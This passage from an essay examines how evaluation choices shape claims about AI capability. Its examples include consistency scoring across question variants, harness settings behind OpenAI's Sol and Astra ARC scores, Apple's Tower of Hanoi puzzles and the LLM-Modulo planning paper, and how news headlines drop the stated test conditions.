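| Right answers throughout, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5–92.4%, average 85.8% |

One person could say that these models can answer elementary questions, another could say that they can't do so dependably, and both could cite the same study. Much of the difference between the first and last rows follows from simple arithmetic. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only about 89% of the time, even if no variant is harder than the others. The choice of measure matters far more for weaker models. In one case, the share of families with at least one right answer was 80.1 percentage points higher than the share in which every answer was right.

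Kelly and colleagues ask whether the models lack the ability to answer these questions or use it inconsistently. The perfect scores in the second row suggest inconsistency but don't prove it, because a model that always solves one variant and never solves another would get the same credit for the family.

We also can't tell from the study how often models fail on easy questions in general, because each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is weaker evidence about the text-only tasks in most capability disputes.

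Kosinski's and Apple's scoring rules also required consistency, but a reader who sees only the final percentage may not notice how strict the rules were.

### Does the diagnosis excuse too much?

After any failure, a defender can blame a condition that nobody has tried changing, which was Dentella and colleagues' worry about grammar tests.

A test condition explains a model's failure only if changing the condition changes the result. OpenAI blamed the harness for Sol's low score, changed two settings and nearly tripled the score on the public games. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed the Tower of Hanoi when asked for only a few moves at a time, so the output limit did not explain its failures. A condition can also explain only part of a low score. With the new settings, Sol scored 38.3%, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimated the average human tester had scored.

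Another objection is that adding the test conditions to a claim produces agreement by weakening what people said. Apple's researchers reported that three models failed certain puzzles without tools, but they also suggested that current reasoning models might face fundamental barriers. Kambhampati's claim that language models only retrieve likely text also goes beyond GPT-4's score in Blocksworld. This objection is correct, and it limits what the diagnosis can explain. Agreement about the scores doesn't settle these broader claims, which need evidence about how the models work or how widely the results hold.

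Authors may also complain that they stated their conditions and only the headlines left them out. The abstract of *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* supports this complaint, since it says that the models cannot plan or check plans "by themselves", and the title adds that they can help. Anyone who cites the paper as denying that GPT-4 could find plans with a verifier's help has ignored both. However, the abstract applies its claim to autoregressive language models in general, without naming a model or a date. That omission mattered because later models did learn to plan without help.

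*The Illusion of Thinking* is a more mixed case. Its main title gives no conditions, but the abstract limits the accuracy collapse to puzzles beyond a certain complexity and adds that the models' reasoning shrank although they had tokens left. The abstract includes the conditions being studied but omits some that were taken for granted. It doesn't mention that the models had no tools or that they had to write out every move, which were two of the conditions that critics attacked most. A careful reader could have found the second condition in the body of the paper, which described the moves the models had to write.

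A test condition can be lost in news coverage even when the testers publish it clearly, as happened with Astra. ARC Prize labeled both harnesses, but news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the official harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the harness. But the corrected headline overcorrects. Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8% in the official harness, so most of the improvement in the misleading comparison came from the better model.
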